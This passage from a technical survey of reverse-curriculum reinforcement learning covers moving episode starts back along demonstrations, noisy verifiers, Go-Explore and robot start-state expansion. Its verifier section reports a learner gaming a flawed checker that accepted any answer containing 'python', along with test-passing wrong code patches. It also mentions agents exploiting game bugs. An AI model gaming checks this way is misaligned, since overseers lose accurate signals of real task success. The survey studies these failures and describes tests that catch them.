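The learner can search for its own solutions without outside help. Setlur and colleagues sample answers from the untrained model until one is correct. At a success rate of 0.1%, this takes 1,000 attempts on average, but there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 all fail. To have a 95% chance of finding a solution, the trainer has to allow for about 3,000 attempts.

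The hardest problems take up most of the sampling. If nine problems have a success rate of 10% and a tenth has 0.01%, the first nine take about 90 attempts in total and the last takes about 10,000. The trainer should therefore limit the attempts per problem and look for another source of solutions when sampling reaches the limit. Setlur and colleagues point out that earlier training runs may already have produced solutions, and that a model from another family can also supply them.

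If the environment has snapshots, the search takes less computation, because a failed attempt often starts well. In SPROUT, the model reads the test results of its failed attempt, chooses up to four points to restart from, and then makes up to three more attempts. GPT 5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a set of long programming problems, with one attempt each, and 85.8% with this procedure. That was more than it solved with four independent attempts, and across the models tested the procedure used 32–52% as many tokens as four attempts did. The comparison somewhat favours SPROUT, because its model is given the test results, but this doesn't matter for collecting training solutions as long as the tests are available.

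One recorded route also gives a narrow set of starting points. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, trained language-model agents backwards along successful recordings of household and online-shopping tasks. As the starting point moved back, the agents' attempts became more alike. In the shopping task, the openings of eight attempts led to an average of about four different situations early in this backward stage and about two later. The agent bought the right product in 68.8% of cases after the backward stage alone, and in 74.7% after a second stage in which it explored from the true beginning. Du and colleagues say their method is of limited use where successful recordings or reliable resets are missing.

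### A check on success that can be trusted

An automatic verifier can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The rule-based checkers for mathematics in Gupta and Joshi's survey mostly err by rejecting correct answers. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers, often because of notation. Program tests tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In 28.5% of a sample of software repair tasks, an attacker that kept revising its attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

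If the errors are random, their effect on learning is simple to work out. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematical answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so $J$, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, was about 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that noise mainly slows learning when $J$ is positive. At zero the learner gets no useful signal, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise showed the predicted change at zero.

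Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average reward on held-out problems stayed within one percentage point of the result without noise. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. This kind of noise is mild because each group's comparison is either exactly right or exactly backwards, and more often right. When a four-billion-parameter model judged the programs instead, the best reward was 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 for real tests. Each judge had only one training run, but the gap between the two judges is large.

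Plesner and colleagues trained on whole problems, so their results do not directly show what happens when training starts near the end of a solution. With a noisy verifier, a late start can increase the share of rewards that go to correct answers by raising the learner's success rate. Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers at random and never rejects a correct one. If the learner answers correctly 1% of the time, only about 17% of its rewards are for correct answers. If a later start raises its success rate to 50%, that share rises to about 95%.

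Noise can also mislead the trainer, who uses the measured success rate to decide when to move the start back. If the true rate is $s$, the measured rate is $\rho^+ + J s$. If 20% of wrong answers are accepted, a learner that always fails appears to succeed 20% of the time. Salimans and Chen moved the start back when the success rate reached 20%, which was safe because they measured success by the game's score. If 15% of correct answers are rejected, a perfect learner appears to succeed only 85% of the time, and a trainer who requires 90% will never move the start back.

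Verifier errors that the learner can learn to trigger are worse than random ones. In an experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and the model's true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. A late start also gives some protection against such errors. Before any division by the standard deviation, a trick that always earns the reward has an advantage of 0.99 when the average success rate is 1%, but only 0.1 when the rate is already 90%. But if the learner finds the trick anyway, its measured success will stay near 100% at every starting point, so the trainer will quickly move the start back to the beginning as if the task were solved.

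Two easy tests catch many of these problems. The first is to run every recorded solution through the verifier, as Plesner and colleagues did with the reference programs for their tasks. If the verifier rejects the recorded ending, a learner that starts just before it may get no reward for doing the right thing. The second is to check whether the verifier accepts empty answers or deliberately wrong endings. If no verifier passes both tests, the recordings can still be used for imitation learning, which needs no reward.

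### Working without resets

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* by Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) replaces the reset with a second policy that plays the opening. This *guide policy* can come from imitation, from earlier reinforcement learning or from hand-written rules. It must be able to choose actions from what it observes and should do better than chance. The procedure, for a task of at most $H$ steps, is as follows:

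1. Every episode begins at the task's normal start. The guide plays the first $h$ steps, and the learner plays the remaining $H-h$. At first $h$ is close to $H$.
2. The trainer adds the episode to the training data and updates the learner.
3. When the guide and learner together reach a set level of performance, the trainer reduces $h$, so that the learner takes over earlier.
4. At $h=0$ the learner plays the whole task and the guide is no longer needed.

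The trainer still has to reset the environment to its usual start, but never to a state partway through the task. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later application of the idea, describes the guide as changing the task's start states into easier ones. These states also vary more than those along a single recording, because the guide rarely acts exactly the same way twice. However, the trainer has to run the guide's steps in every episode, much as with replay.

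The guide can be quite poor. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up any object from a table, using camera images. A policy that copied 20 demonstrations succeeded 19% of the time. QT-Opt, a standard reinforcement learning method, never succeeded with the same demonstrations in its training data, but it reached 91% with a guide trained to copy them. With 200 demonstrations, QT-Opt reached 92% with or without a guide. When the arm had to pick up one particular object, QT-Opt with 20 demonstrations succeeded 29% of the time without a guide and 54% with one.

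A second set of tests used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The guide came from a fixed collection of recorded steps, and the comparison method, implicit Q-learning, started from the same collection. In the medium-sized maze with fixed start and goal locations, 100,000 recorded steps gave a score of 32.8 without the guide and 86.7 with it. A million steps gave 92.8 without the guide and 91.1 with it, and a thousand gave zero in both cases. The guide therefore helped most when there were enough good data to produce a useful guide but too few for implicit Q-learning to do well alone. On another task, in which a simulated hand opens a door, the guide lowered the score from 50.2 to 28.5 with the full data set.

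Uchendu and colleagues also tried a version that chose the handover point at random in each episode. On the grasping tasks, it learned more slowly at first than the gradual handover but ended about as well. In the medium maze with 100,000 recorded steps, it scored 56.2, compared with 86.7 for the gradual handover. The researchers suggest that most of the benefit may come from the good states the guide reaches, and less from the order in which the learner meets them.

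Their theoretical guarantee also requires the guide to visit the states that an optimal policy would visit, although it may choose bad actions there. This requirement is close to Kakade and Langford's condition on restarts, and a simplified version of the method is the same as the backward algorithm of Bagnell and colleagues. A guide that goes to the wrong places can be worse than no guide. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide that stands still in a maze. Until the handover comes early enough, the learner has too few steps left to reach the goal, so it may learn more slowly than if it had explored at random from the start.

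## Moving the start back along one recorded game: Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* suits a reverse curriculum well because an emulator can load any saved moment of the game, a person can record a successful run, and the game's score measures the agent's performance. Salimans and Chen still had to decide what counted as playing well, and how well the agent should play before they moved the start back.

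### The procedure

Their program runs many copies of the game at once. A *worker* plays each copy with the current policy, and a central *optimizer* collects the results and updates the policy. The optimizer also keeps a *reset point*, which is a moment in the recording. This point begins at the end of the game and moves towards the start.

1. Each worker picks a starting moment at random from a small window of the recording just before the reset point, and loads the game state for that moment. The window gives the workers slightly different situations to practise on.
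2. The worker warms up the policy network's memory on the recorded actions from just before the starting moment.
3. From the starting moment on, the agent chooses its own actions until the episode ends.
4. The worker compares the agent's points with the points the demonstrator earned from the same moment to the end. If the agent earned at least as many, the episode counts as a success.
5. The optimizer updates the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, in this case Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. It masks the warm-up actions, so they don't affect the update.
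6. If at least 20% of the episodes succeeded, the optimizer moves the reset point back by a fixed number of steps. Training ends when the reset point reaches the start of the game.

Suppose the demonstrator has 60,000 points at some moment and finishes with 71,500. An agent that starts from that moment succeeds if it earns another 11,500 points by any route.

A threshold of 20% is hard to meet over a long game. If the rest of the game contains 100 dangerous moments, an agent must survive each one 98.4% of the time to get through them all in 20% of its attempts. To get through in 90% of attempts, it would need to survive each one 99.9% of the time.

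### The run and its score

The demonstration scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. Salimans and Chen could reach that score only with their tool for rewinding the game, and expert players score more than ten times as much without such a tool. Training ran for two weeks with 1,024 workers on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames. If these are the console's own frames, at 60 a second, that is about 26 years of continuous play. Salimans and Chen also found that such a long recording required a much larger network than is usual for Atari games.

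The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes of play. The highest earlier result in the paper's comparison was 41,098, from an agent that learned from YouTube videos of the game.

The agent beat its demonstrator partly by picking up more diamonds along the way. It also used a feature of the game that Salimans and Chen had not known about. A key that the player has taken reappears after enough time, and the agent took it again and continued by a different route. The success rule in step 4 allowed this because it counts only points.

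The run was too expensive to repeat, so Salimans and Chen could not measure how reliably the method works.

### What the agent had not learned

The 74,500 points came from a game with almost no chance in it. The Atari console is deterministic, so the same actions at the same times always give the same result, and by the end of training the policy itself chose its actions with little randomness. Salimans and Chen then disturbed the agent in three ways:

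| Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 idle steps before play begins | Most games still reached at least the demonstrator's score |
| A 25% chance at every frame of repeating the last action ("sticky actions") | 10,000 points on average |
| A 1% chance of a random action, held for four steps | 8,400 points on average |

The idle steps change the timing of every moving hazard, so a memorized list of button presses would fail. The agent had therefore learned to respond to what was on the screen. But idle steps disturb only the opening, while sticky actions can spoil any jump in the game, and the agent couldn't recover from the situations that followed. Salimans and Chen observe informally that people's scores also drop under such disturbances, though by less.

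The method failed on two other Atari games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*. Salimans and Chen think this was partly because the agent rarely reaches the exact states in the recording, so it must generalize between similar ones. They had recorded the demonstration with a different frame skip (the number of frames for which the game holds each action) from the agent's, and the randomness in the agent's policy added further differences. The agent generalized well in *Montezuma's Revenge* but much less well in the other two games, perhaps because they are harder to see. It saw a grey image of 105 by 80 pixels, and Salimans and Chen themselves found *Gravitar* and *Pitfall* difficult to play at reduced resolution. Larger networks helped somewhat.

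The other cause was the balance between random and fixed behaviour. An agent needs some randomness to keep discovering things, but too much causes too many mistakes for it to finish a long game. The trainer controls this balance mainly with an *entropy bonus*, a term in the training objective that favours varied actions. The right setting is hard to find in a reverse curriculum because the episodes keep getting longer, and a rate of random mistakes that does little harm in a short episode ruins a long one. Salimans and Chen found a setting that worked for *Montezuma's Revenge* by carefully tuning it together with the learning rate and the scale of the rewards. They found none that worked for the full curriculum in *Gravitar* or *Pitfall*.

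### Recorded states in random order

Hosu and Rebedea had already tried *Montezuma's Revenge* by starting episodes from 100 recorded states in random order. Their agent used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and learns from a store of past steps. They ended every training episode after 30 seconds. The game has no penalty for standing still, so longer episodes would have filled the store with steps in which nothing happened.

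After 50 million frames, the agent averaged 379 points, compared with 177 for random play. In *Private Eye*, a detective game with similarly rare rewards, it scored 1,264, while random play lost 41 points. Both tests began from another 100 states of human play, so they don't show whether the agent could play from the beginning. It collected rewards near its starting points, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* it did not learn to avoid monsters, because losing a life did not change the score. Most of the recorded states in that game also had no reward nearby, so starting from them at random left much of the original difficulty.

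Hosu and Rebedea also put human play directly into the agent's store of past steps. They recorded 1.2 million frames, about five and a half hours of play, and drew half of every training batch from them. That agent scored 218, a little better than random play, although it trained for less than a third as long.

The order of the starting points cannot explain the whole difference between 379 and 74,500 points, because Salimans and Chen also trained for a thousand times as many frames, used a different algorithm and a larger network, and tested from the beginning of the game. They considered the backward order essential but published no scores for random order under their own conditions.

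### A timetable fixed in advance

Resnick and colleagues' method, Backplay, provides a closer test of order. It also moves the start back along a recording, but on a schedule set before training, regardless of the agent's success rate. One of their tasks was a maze of 24 by 24 squares with 120 randomly placed walls. Each round of training contained 102,400 steps of play. For the first 350 rounds, the agent started fewer than four steps from the end of the recorded path. For the next 350, it started four to seven steps away, then eight to 15, and so on, until round 1,750, when every episode began at the true start.

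The recordings came from a path-finding program. Some followed the shortest path, and others took about five or ten steps more than necessary. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.03 for every step. After 2,000 rounds on 100 mazes, these were the shares of mazes in which it reached the goal within five steps of the shortest path:

| Training method | Shortest recordings | Five steps too long | Ten steps too long |
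|---|---|---|---|
| Backplay | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Random points on the recording | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Florensa and colleagues' method | 51% | 77% | 69% |

Florensa and colleagues' method starts from the goal and uses no recordings, so only the mazes differ in that row. An agent that always started at the beginning never came within five steps of the shortest path in any maze.

In these mazes, having a recording mattered much more than the order of the starting points. Backward order mainly saved time. With the shortest recordings, Backplay had a high success rate by round 1,800, while random starts took until about round 3,000. The apparent benefit of poorer recordings is probably an artefact, because all the recordings were about equally long, so one with ten wasted steps came from a maze with a shorter best path. None of the methods produced an agent that could solve new mazes.

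The order of the starting points made more difference in *Pommerman*, a four-player game on an 11-by-11 grid. Players lay bombs to destroy walls and each other, and the last one alive wins. Resnick and colleagues gave their agent 1 point for a win and −1 for anything else. Its three opponents were copies of the program that had won a competition in June 2018, and the recordings came from games between copies of the same program. An agent that started every game at the beginning learned not to use bombs at all, because a beginner's bombs often kill the player who lays them, and this left it no good way to win. In the clearest comparison, neither this agent nor one that used random starts learned anything of note, while an agent trained with Backplay regularly beat the opponents.

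When Resnick and colleagues trained with recordings from 100 maps, their agent won at least 80% of its games on about half of those maps. On ten maps it had never seen, it won 416 of 1,000 games, with win rates per map between 18% and 85%. For comparison, when four copies of the competition winner play each other, each wins about 20% of games and the rest are ties. The agent also learned to "throw" bombs, which neither its demonstrator nor any earlier competitor had done. Recordings of the runner-up worked too, though the results varied more between training runs.

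### How fast to move back

The two groups disagree about when to move the start back. Salimans and Chen tried a fixed schedule and found that they needed to adjust the start to the agent's progress. Resnick and colleagues tried waiting until the agent reached a set success rate, and report that this "worked but was too slow". They suspect that the agent only needs enough experience of each stretch to judge roughly how valuable the states there are, and can perfect its play later.

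Both findings could be right for their own tasks. A *Pommerman* game lasts at most 800 steps, and Resnick and colleagues covered it in seven stages. Salimans and Chen's recording was many times longer, and to set a fixed timetable they would have had to predict how long the agent would need for each ladder and skull. The threshold also matters, because at 20% the start can move long before the agent has mastered a stretch, while requiring near-perfect play means waiting much longer.

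Resnick and colleagues advise erring on the side of moving the start back too slowly. In their experience, staying too long at one stage only wastes time, but moving on too early can stop the agent from learning. The success rate usually dropped sharply at each move and then recovered. Occasionally it fell to zero when the start reached the true beginning. Some of those agents also recovered, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

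### When a recording helps

Resnick and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which only the distance to the goal matters. The goal is $M$ steps away, and each action takes the agent one step closer with probability $\alpha$. If the trainer moves the start back $m$ steps at a time, the amount of experience needed grows as

$$\frac{M^2}{m}\,\alpha^{-m}.$$

With random starting points it grows as $M^3/\alpha$, and when starting from the beginning it is at least of the order of $M\alpha^{-M/2}$. For a goal 20 steps away and a one-in-four chance of moving closer, the expressions give 1,600 for a curriculum that moves back one step at a time, 32,000 for random starting points and about 21 million for starting from the beginning. The expressions leave out constant factors, so only the rough proportions are meaningful.

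In this model, unlike in the coin-flip task, the agent can undo a wrong move, so the number of steps grows exponentially only if the agent tends to move away from the goal. If it is equally likely to move closer or further away, it reaches the goal in about $M^2$ steps, or 400 in this example, and has little need of a curriculum.

Three sketched mazes show what the model leaves out. In a wide open maze, a recording keeps the agent near the goal, where it can learn something. In a maze with narrow passages, it keeps the agent out of a large side chamber where it could get lost. In the third, the recording takes a long detour, although a much shorter route begins near the start. Resnick and colleagues expect Backplay to do worse than ordinary training there, because the agent spends most of its early training on the detour. An agent that always begins at the start may find the shorter route.

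A single recording also helps little if the task starts somewhere different each time. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a tree in which the agent starts at a random leaf and has to reach the root. One recorded path lies in one half of the tree, so an agent that starts in the other half reaches none of the recorded states before the root.

### Recordings that a program finds for itself

The methods of Salimans and Chen and of Resnick and colleagues need a person or program that can already play the game. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, replaced this demonstrator with an automatic search that uses no neural network. Their program keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached, each with a saved game state and the list of actions that led there. It picks a situation, loads the saved state, takes 100 random actions, most of them repeats of the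 previous one, and adds any new situations to the archive. A situation is new if its screen, shrunk to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels, matches none already in the archive.

Loading saved states made the search practical. In the runs that finished the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the search took 640 million frames on average, and replaying the actions each time would have raised that to 33 billion. *TopoExplore* (2026), a later study of this kind of search, notes that replay also leaves fewer steps for exploring if every attempt has a fixed length.

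The search finished the first level in 57 of 100 runs, but each result was only a list of button presses for a deterministic game. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore added a second phase, called *robustification*. They trained a network with Salimans and Chen's backward method, using the lists as demonstrations, and added idle steps and sticky actions during training. Salimans and Chen had used sticky actions only in testing.

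Only 40% of attempts succeeded with one demonstration, but all five training runs with ten demonstrations succeeded. The program picks one of the ten at random for each episode and keeps a separate reset point for each recording. Training succeeds once the agent can match any one recording from the beginning, so a passage that is too hard in one doesn't prevent the run from succeeding. Ecoffet and colleagues also lowered the success threshold from 20% to 10% and changed how often the start could move, so the number of recordings may not explain the whole improvement.

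The resulting agents scored 43,763 on average with the noise on, compared with 34,900 for an expert human player. This second phase took about 2.4 days on 16 graphics processors, longer than the search. It used about a fiftieth of Salimans and Chen's processor time, although most of the recordings finished only the first level.

### What the recording has to contain

A second version of the search used some knowledge of the game: the player's position, the room, the level and the keys. The final network still saw only the screen. This search completed all three of the game's distinct levels, and after the backward phase the agents scored 666,474 on average. Their recordings had scored only 35,200 to 51,900, less than the 71,500 of Salimans and Chen's human recording. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the agents' advantage over the human recording to the fact that the agents' recordings finished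 the third level and the human one did not. Every later level is almost identical to the third, so an agent that could finish it could go on, and the agents solved about 50 levels on average.

In 51 of the 57 successful runs of the first search, the highest-scoring recording relied on a bug that keeps the player in a treasure room where gems never stop appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these recordings before training so that the agent would not have to match a score that depended on the bug.

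*Pitfall*, where Salimans and Chen had failed, required changes to the method. Its treasures are worth 2,000 to 5,000 points, while many mistakes lose only a few. Atari programs commonly clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so a treasure gains no more than the smallest mistake loses. Ecoffet and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 0.001 instead, because clipping had made learning nearly impossible.

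They also had to relax a rule that ends hopeless episodes early to save time. The program stops an episode if the agent has fewer points than the demonstrator had 50 steps earlier. This can stop an agent that has done exactly what the demonstrator did. If both lose a point at step 20, for example, the program compares the agent's score at step 50 with the demonstrator's score at step 0, before the loss. They fixed this by letting the agent fall 250 points behind.

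Even then, all five attempts with full-length recordings failed. Ecoffet and colleagues cut the recordings to about half their length, and the agents scored 59,494 on average, more than the best recording's 45,643. They suspect that the longer recordings failed because many rooms in *Pitfall* look the same but require the player to run in opposite directions. To choose correctly, the agent has to remember where it came from, and an episode that starts in the middle of a recording leaves out most of that history. However, each failed attempt used one recording and each successful one used four, so length may not be the only reason.

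A search in an environment without randomness can also find recordings that depend on luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy road, either directly or by a bridge. If the traffic is the same every time, the search will eventually find a gap that lets the robot run straight across, which is shorter than using the bridge. No policy can repeat this reliably once the traffic varies, so the backward phase fails. Supplying several recordings helps if at least one uses the bridge.

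### Later scores

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, applied the two phases to eleven difficult Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2021. These are the average scores for five of the games:

| Game | Search, without noise | After backward training, with noise | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 24,758 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
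| *Pitfall* | 6,945 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| *Gravitar* | 13,385 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| *Private Eye* | 60,529 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 3,074 | 2,281 | 1,187 |

The score rose in seven of the eleven games, fell in three and stayed the same in one. Part of the rise comes from giving each training run ten recordings, since the agent can follow the best of them. On *Gravitar*, the other game on which Salimans and Chen had failed, the agent kept a little more than half of its score once the noise was on.

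When the search used game-specific knowledge, the average score after backward training was 1,731,645 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, above the human record of 1.2 million. A time limit kept that score down, and without it one agent frequently passed 40 million. In *Pitfall*, the average was 102,571, close to the maximum of 112,000.

None of these scores is a current record. Other methods that used no demonstrations were also improving. In 2020, a program called Agent57 exceeded average human scores on the whole set of Atari games, though Ecoffet and colleagues point out that its tests were easier and mostly free of randomness.

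Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that needs neither saved states nor a backward phase. It trains a policy to reach a situation chosen from the archive and then explores from there, with noise throughout. Using game-specific knowledge, it scored 97,728 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 in *Pitfall*. Both scores were far below those achieved with saved states and backward training, although they were still rising when training stopped.

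The two-phase method also worked outside games, on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO alone found no reward in a billion frames. The search found successful movements for every shelf, and backward training turned them into reliable policies in 198 of 200 runs.

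## Robots: expanding the start states outward from the goal

Ecoffet and colleagues trained a robot arm on movements that a search had already found. Florensa and colleagues' method needs only one finished state, such as a ring at the bottom of a peg, and finds the other starting points itself.

### The procedure

The program keeps a list of starting points, which at first contains only the goal. Each round of training has four steps:

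1. The program picks a state from the list at random, loads it and takes 50 random actions. It adds every state on this walk to the list, so a later walk can begin where an earlier one ended. When it has 10,000 states, it keeps 200 of them at random.
2. It adds 100 starting points that it kept in earlier rounds, so that the policy doesn't forget them.
3. It trains the policy from these 300 starts with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy.
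4. It keeps the starts from which the policy reached the goal between 10% and 90% of the time. The next round's walks begin there.

If the policy succeeds from a start state less than 10% of the time, it gets almost no reward to learn from, and if it succeeds more than 90% of the time, it has little left to learn. The method assumes that when the policy has partly mastered one start state, it has usually partly mastered the nearby ones too.

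The walks take only 10,000 simulated steps per round, compared with about 250,000 for the five TRPO updates. To save more steps, the program estimates the success rate from each start using the training episodes instead of separate tests. This makes the 10% and 90% limits rough. An episode can last 500 steps in most of the tasks, so a round may contain as few as 500 episodes, fewer than two per start. Florensa and colleagues found the estimate good enough in practice.

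The method adds noise to the robot's actions rather than its position, partly because a changed position may be physically impossible. Distance in space is also a poor guide to difficulty. A ring lying beside the peg may be as close to its goal as a ring halfway down the peg, even though the ring on the peg needs only a push. Random actions find states a few movements apart, which is the kind of closeness that matters for learning.

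### Four simulated tasks

Two of the tasks were mazes, one for a moving point and one for a four-legged robot. In the other two, an arm with seven joints had to put a ring on a tight-fitting peg or work a key into a lock. The key had to go in at the right angle, turn 90 degrees clockwise, move forward and turn back. In both arm tasks, the policy had to succeed from any feasible position within 40 centimetres of the goal.

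The baseline used the same learning algorithm but drew its starts evenly from the whole target region. Its final success rate was about 10% on the ring and 2% on the key. The ring was already on the peg in 14% of the test positions, and the key was already in the keyhole in 22%, so the baseline failed even from some positions that were nearly finished. The policies trained outward from the goal also succeeded from a wide range of distant starts.

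In the point maze, the baseline's results varied greatly between runs. If the few early successes all started on one side of the goal, the policy learned to move in the direction that worked from that side, wherever it was in the maze.

The arm tests favour the method in one respect. Florensa and colleagues could not easily sample all feasible arm positions, so they built the test sets by running much longer random walks from the goal. Positions that such walks rarely reach therefore hardly count in the scores.

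In a test without the 10–90% filter, the random walks began from every start of the previous round, including those already mastered and those still too hard. The policy still beat the baseline but learned more slowly. In the point maze, an "oracle" version sampled states from the whole maze, tested the policy from each, and trained only from those within the 10–90% limits. It learned faster and reached a higher success rate, so the random walks do miss some useful starts. But it needed orders of magnitude more simulation, which rules it out for a robot arm.

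Adding a penalty for distance from the goal made little difference in the ring task and did considerable harm in the key task. Near the goal, the policy could learn without the penalty. Further away, distance was a misleading measure of progress, and the penalty led the policy to a poor solution.

### Growth in every direction

The starts spread from the goal in all directions until they cover the starts the task requires. If the required starts lie far away on one side, most of the practice is wasted. The waste grows quickly with the number of joints. If the starts spread equally along seven dimensions, doubling their distance from the goal multiplies the volume to cover by $2^7$, or 128. Florensa and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest biasing the growth towards the required starts when the trainer knows where they are.

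*Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation*, a 2026 paper, describes one way to do this. For each episode, the program picks a goal and a random start, chooses a point on the line between them, and loads the feasible state closest to that point. An optional schedule keeps the point near the goal at first and gradually lets it move as far as the start, so episodes begin short and lengthen at the same rate.

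The set of start states can also grow unevenly. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) used Florensa and colleagues' method to train a simulated arm to grasp an object. Two models with different initial settings mastered quite different regions, and one had large gaps close to the object. Each round's starts are chosen near the previous round's, so a chance imbalance early in training reinforces itself. In this version, a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward, also helps to choose the starts, and a badly trained critic makes the bias worse. Chiu and colleagues trained several learners at once and swapped their critics at intervals, which improved learning speed and final performance.

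When moves are discrete, a random walk from the goal may barely leave it. Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, tested this in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows written instructions. In one level, random walks that began one step from the goal ended back at the goal 34% of the time, so they took the starts from 1,000 recorded solutions instead. Their agent learned to unlock a door and pick up an object in 1.5 million frames, while ordinary PPO never learned the task. The curriculum did not help on levels with very long recordings. In one level where the recordings averaged 53 steps, the agent needed 79 million frames with the curriculum and 58 million with ordinary PPO.

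### Computing which states can reach the goal

Random walks fail more seriously when the robot keeps moving by itself. If a car has to pass through the goal at a certain speed, the useful starts are behind the goal, but random driving from the goal mostly carries the car past it. A drone that runs its rotors at random soon tumbles, and it may not be able to get back to the goal from the states it reaches.

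Ivanovic, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *BaRC*, replace the walk with a calculation. They assume that the trainer has an approximate model of how the robot moves. From this model, their program computes a *backward reachable set*, which contains every state from which some choice of controls would bring the robot to a given state within a short time. The procedure is as follows:

1. Starting from the goal, the program computes the states that could reach it in 0.1 seconds.
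2. It draws 200 new starts from this set and adds 100 that the policy has already mastered.
3. It trains the policy with 20 rounds of PPO and keeps the starts from which the policy succeeds more than half the time.
4. If the policy now succeeds from more than half of the current starts, the program computes the states that could reach the ones it kept, and moves on to those. Otherwise it trains again.

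The policy trains in the full simulator throughout, so the approximate model affects only where episodes begin.

Ivanovic and colleagues tested a simulated car from 100 positions behind the goal. In all five runs, BaRC's policy succeeded from more than 95% of them in under 30 iterations. Florensa and colleagues' method stayed between 20% and 40%, and PPO alone received almost no reward.

In the other test, a drone had to fly past obstacles in a vertical plane. Within four to eight iterations, BaRC's policy learned to reach the goal every time. PPO alone learned to hover in place, which avoids collisions. With an added reward for getting closer to the goal, it hovered slightly closer. The random walks quickly made the drone unstable, and the policy trained on them never learned to fly to the goal.

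Each iteration takes two to three times as long as ordinary PPO, mainly because of the calculation. An exact calculation is impractical for systems with more than five variables, and the drone has six. Ivanovic and colleagues therefore split each system into parts with one or two variables and accept that the resulting set is somewhat too large. The excess only adds a few useless starts to training, though it would be dangerous in a safety proof.

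These results are a limited test of the "approximate" model, because the drone model used the simulator's own equations and the car model left out only the random noise. BaRC still did best in further car tests with hidden wheel slip, biased controls and oversteer. None of the tests involved handling objects. The calculation assumes that the motion changes smoothly with the state, which is no longer true when a ring catches on the edge of a peg. BaRC removes impossible starts, but it still expands in every direction from which the robot could arrive, rather than towards the required starts.

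### Back along each demonstration, then outwards

A few demonstrations solve the problem of which way to move the start, because each one, followed backward, leads from the goal to a real start. But the policy may then work only from those few starts. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency* (Tao, Shukla and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems, in separate stages.

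In the backward stage, every demonstration has its own reset point, which begins at the end:

1. For each episode, the program picks a demonstration, favouring those whose reset points have moved back least. It loads the state at the reset point or a little later.
2. It sets a time limit to suit the distance left. With the usual setting, an agent that starts 60 steps before the end of the recording gets 21 steps to finish.
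3. When the agent has succeeded three times in a row from exactly the reset point, the program moves that point back by four or eight steps, depending on the set of tasks.
4. The stage ends when every reset point has reached the beginning of its demonstration.

The forward stage uses only genuine starts of the task. The program draws 1,000 of them and adds the first state of each demonstration. It gives priority to starts from which the agent has succeeded in at least one of its last five attempts but fewer than 75% of them. Starts with no successes come next, and mastered ones come last. The program also returns to starts it has not tried for a long time. Since the agent can already solve the task from the demonstrations' starts, its first successes from other starts tend to come from similar ones, and the set of starts it can handle grows from there.

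Tao and colleagues tested the method on 21 simulated manipulation tasks that gave a reward only for success. With five demonstrations or fewer, it was the only method tested that had some success on every task, though an existing method called RLPD did slightly better on two of the easier ones. The forward stage mattered most when demonstrations were scarce. In a task where the arm inserts a peg sideways into a block, this stage clearly raised the success rate with ten demonstrations or fewer.

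The choice of demonstrations can determine whether training succeeds. In the peg task, 29 of 30 training runs, each using a different set of five demonstrations, reached a success rate above 80%. Of five more runs using the set that had failed, two succeeded and three stayed near zero.

### Random points along a demonstration

The backward stage can be compared directly with random starts. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, used 100 demonstrations to train a simulated arm to stack blocks, and began episodes at random points in them. Tao and colleagues put this rule into their own method and left the rest unchanged. They then measured how many steps the agent needed before it almost always succeeded from the beginnings of five demonstrations:

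| Starting points | Simulated steps needed |
|---|---|
| Random points in the demonstrations | Not reached in 1,000,000 |
| One schedule for all demonstrations | 415,000 |
| A separate schedule for each, fixed time limit | 335,000 |
| A separate schedule for each, adjusted time limit | 241,000 |

A single schedule for all demonstrations wastes practice because the same point may be easy in one demonstration and very hard in another.

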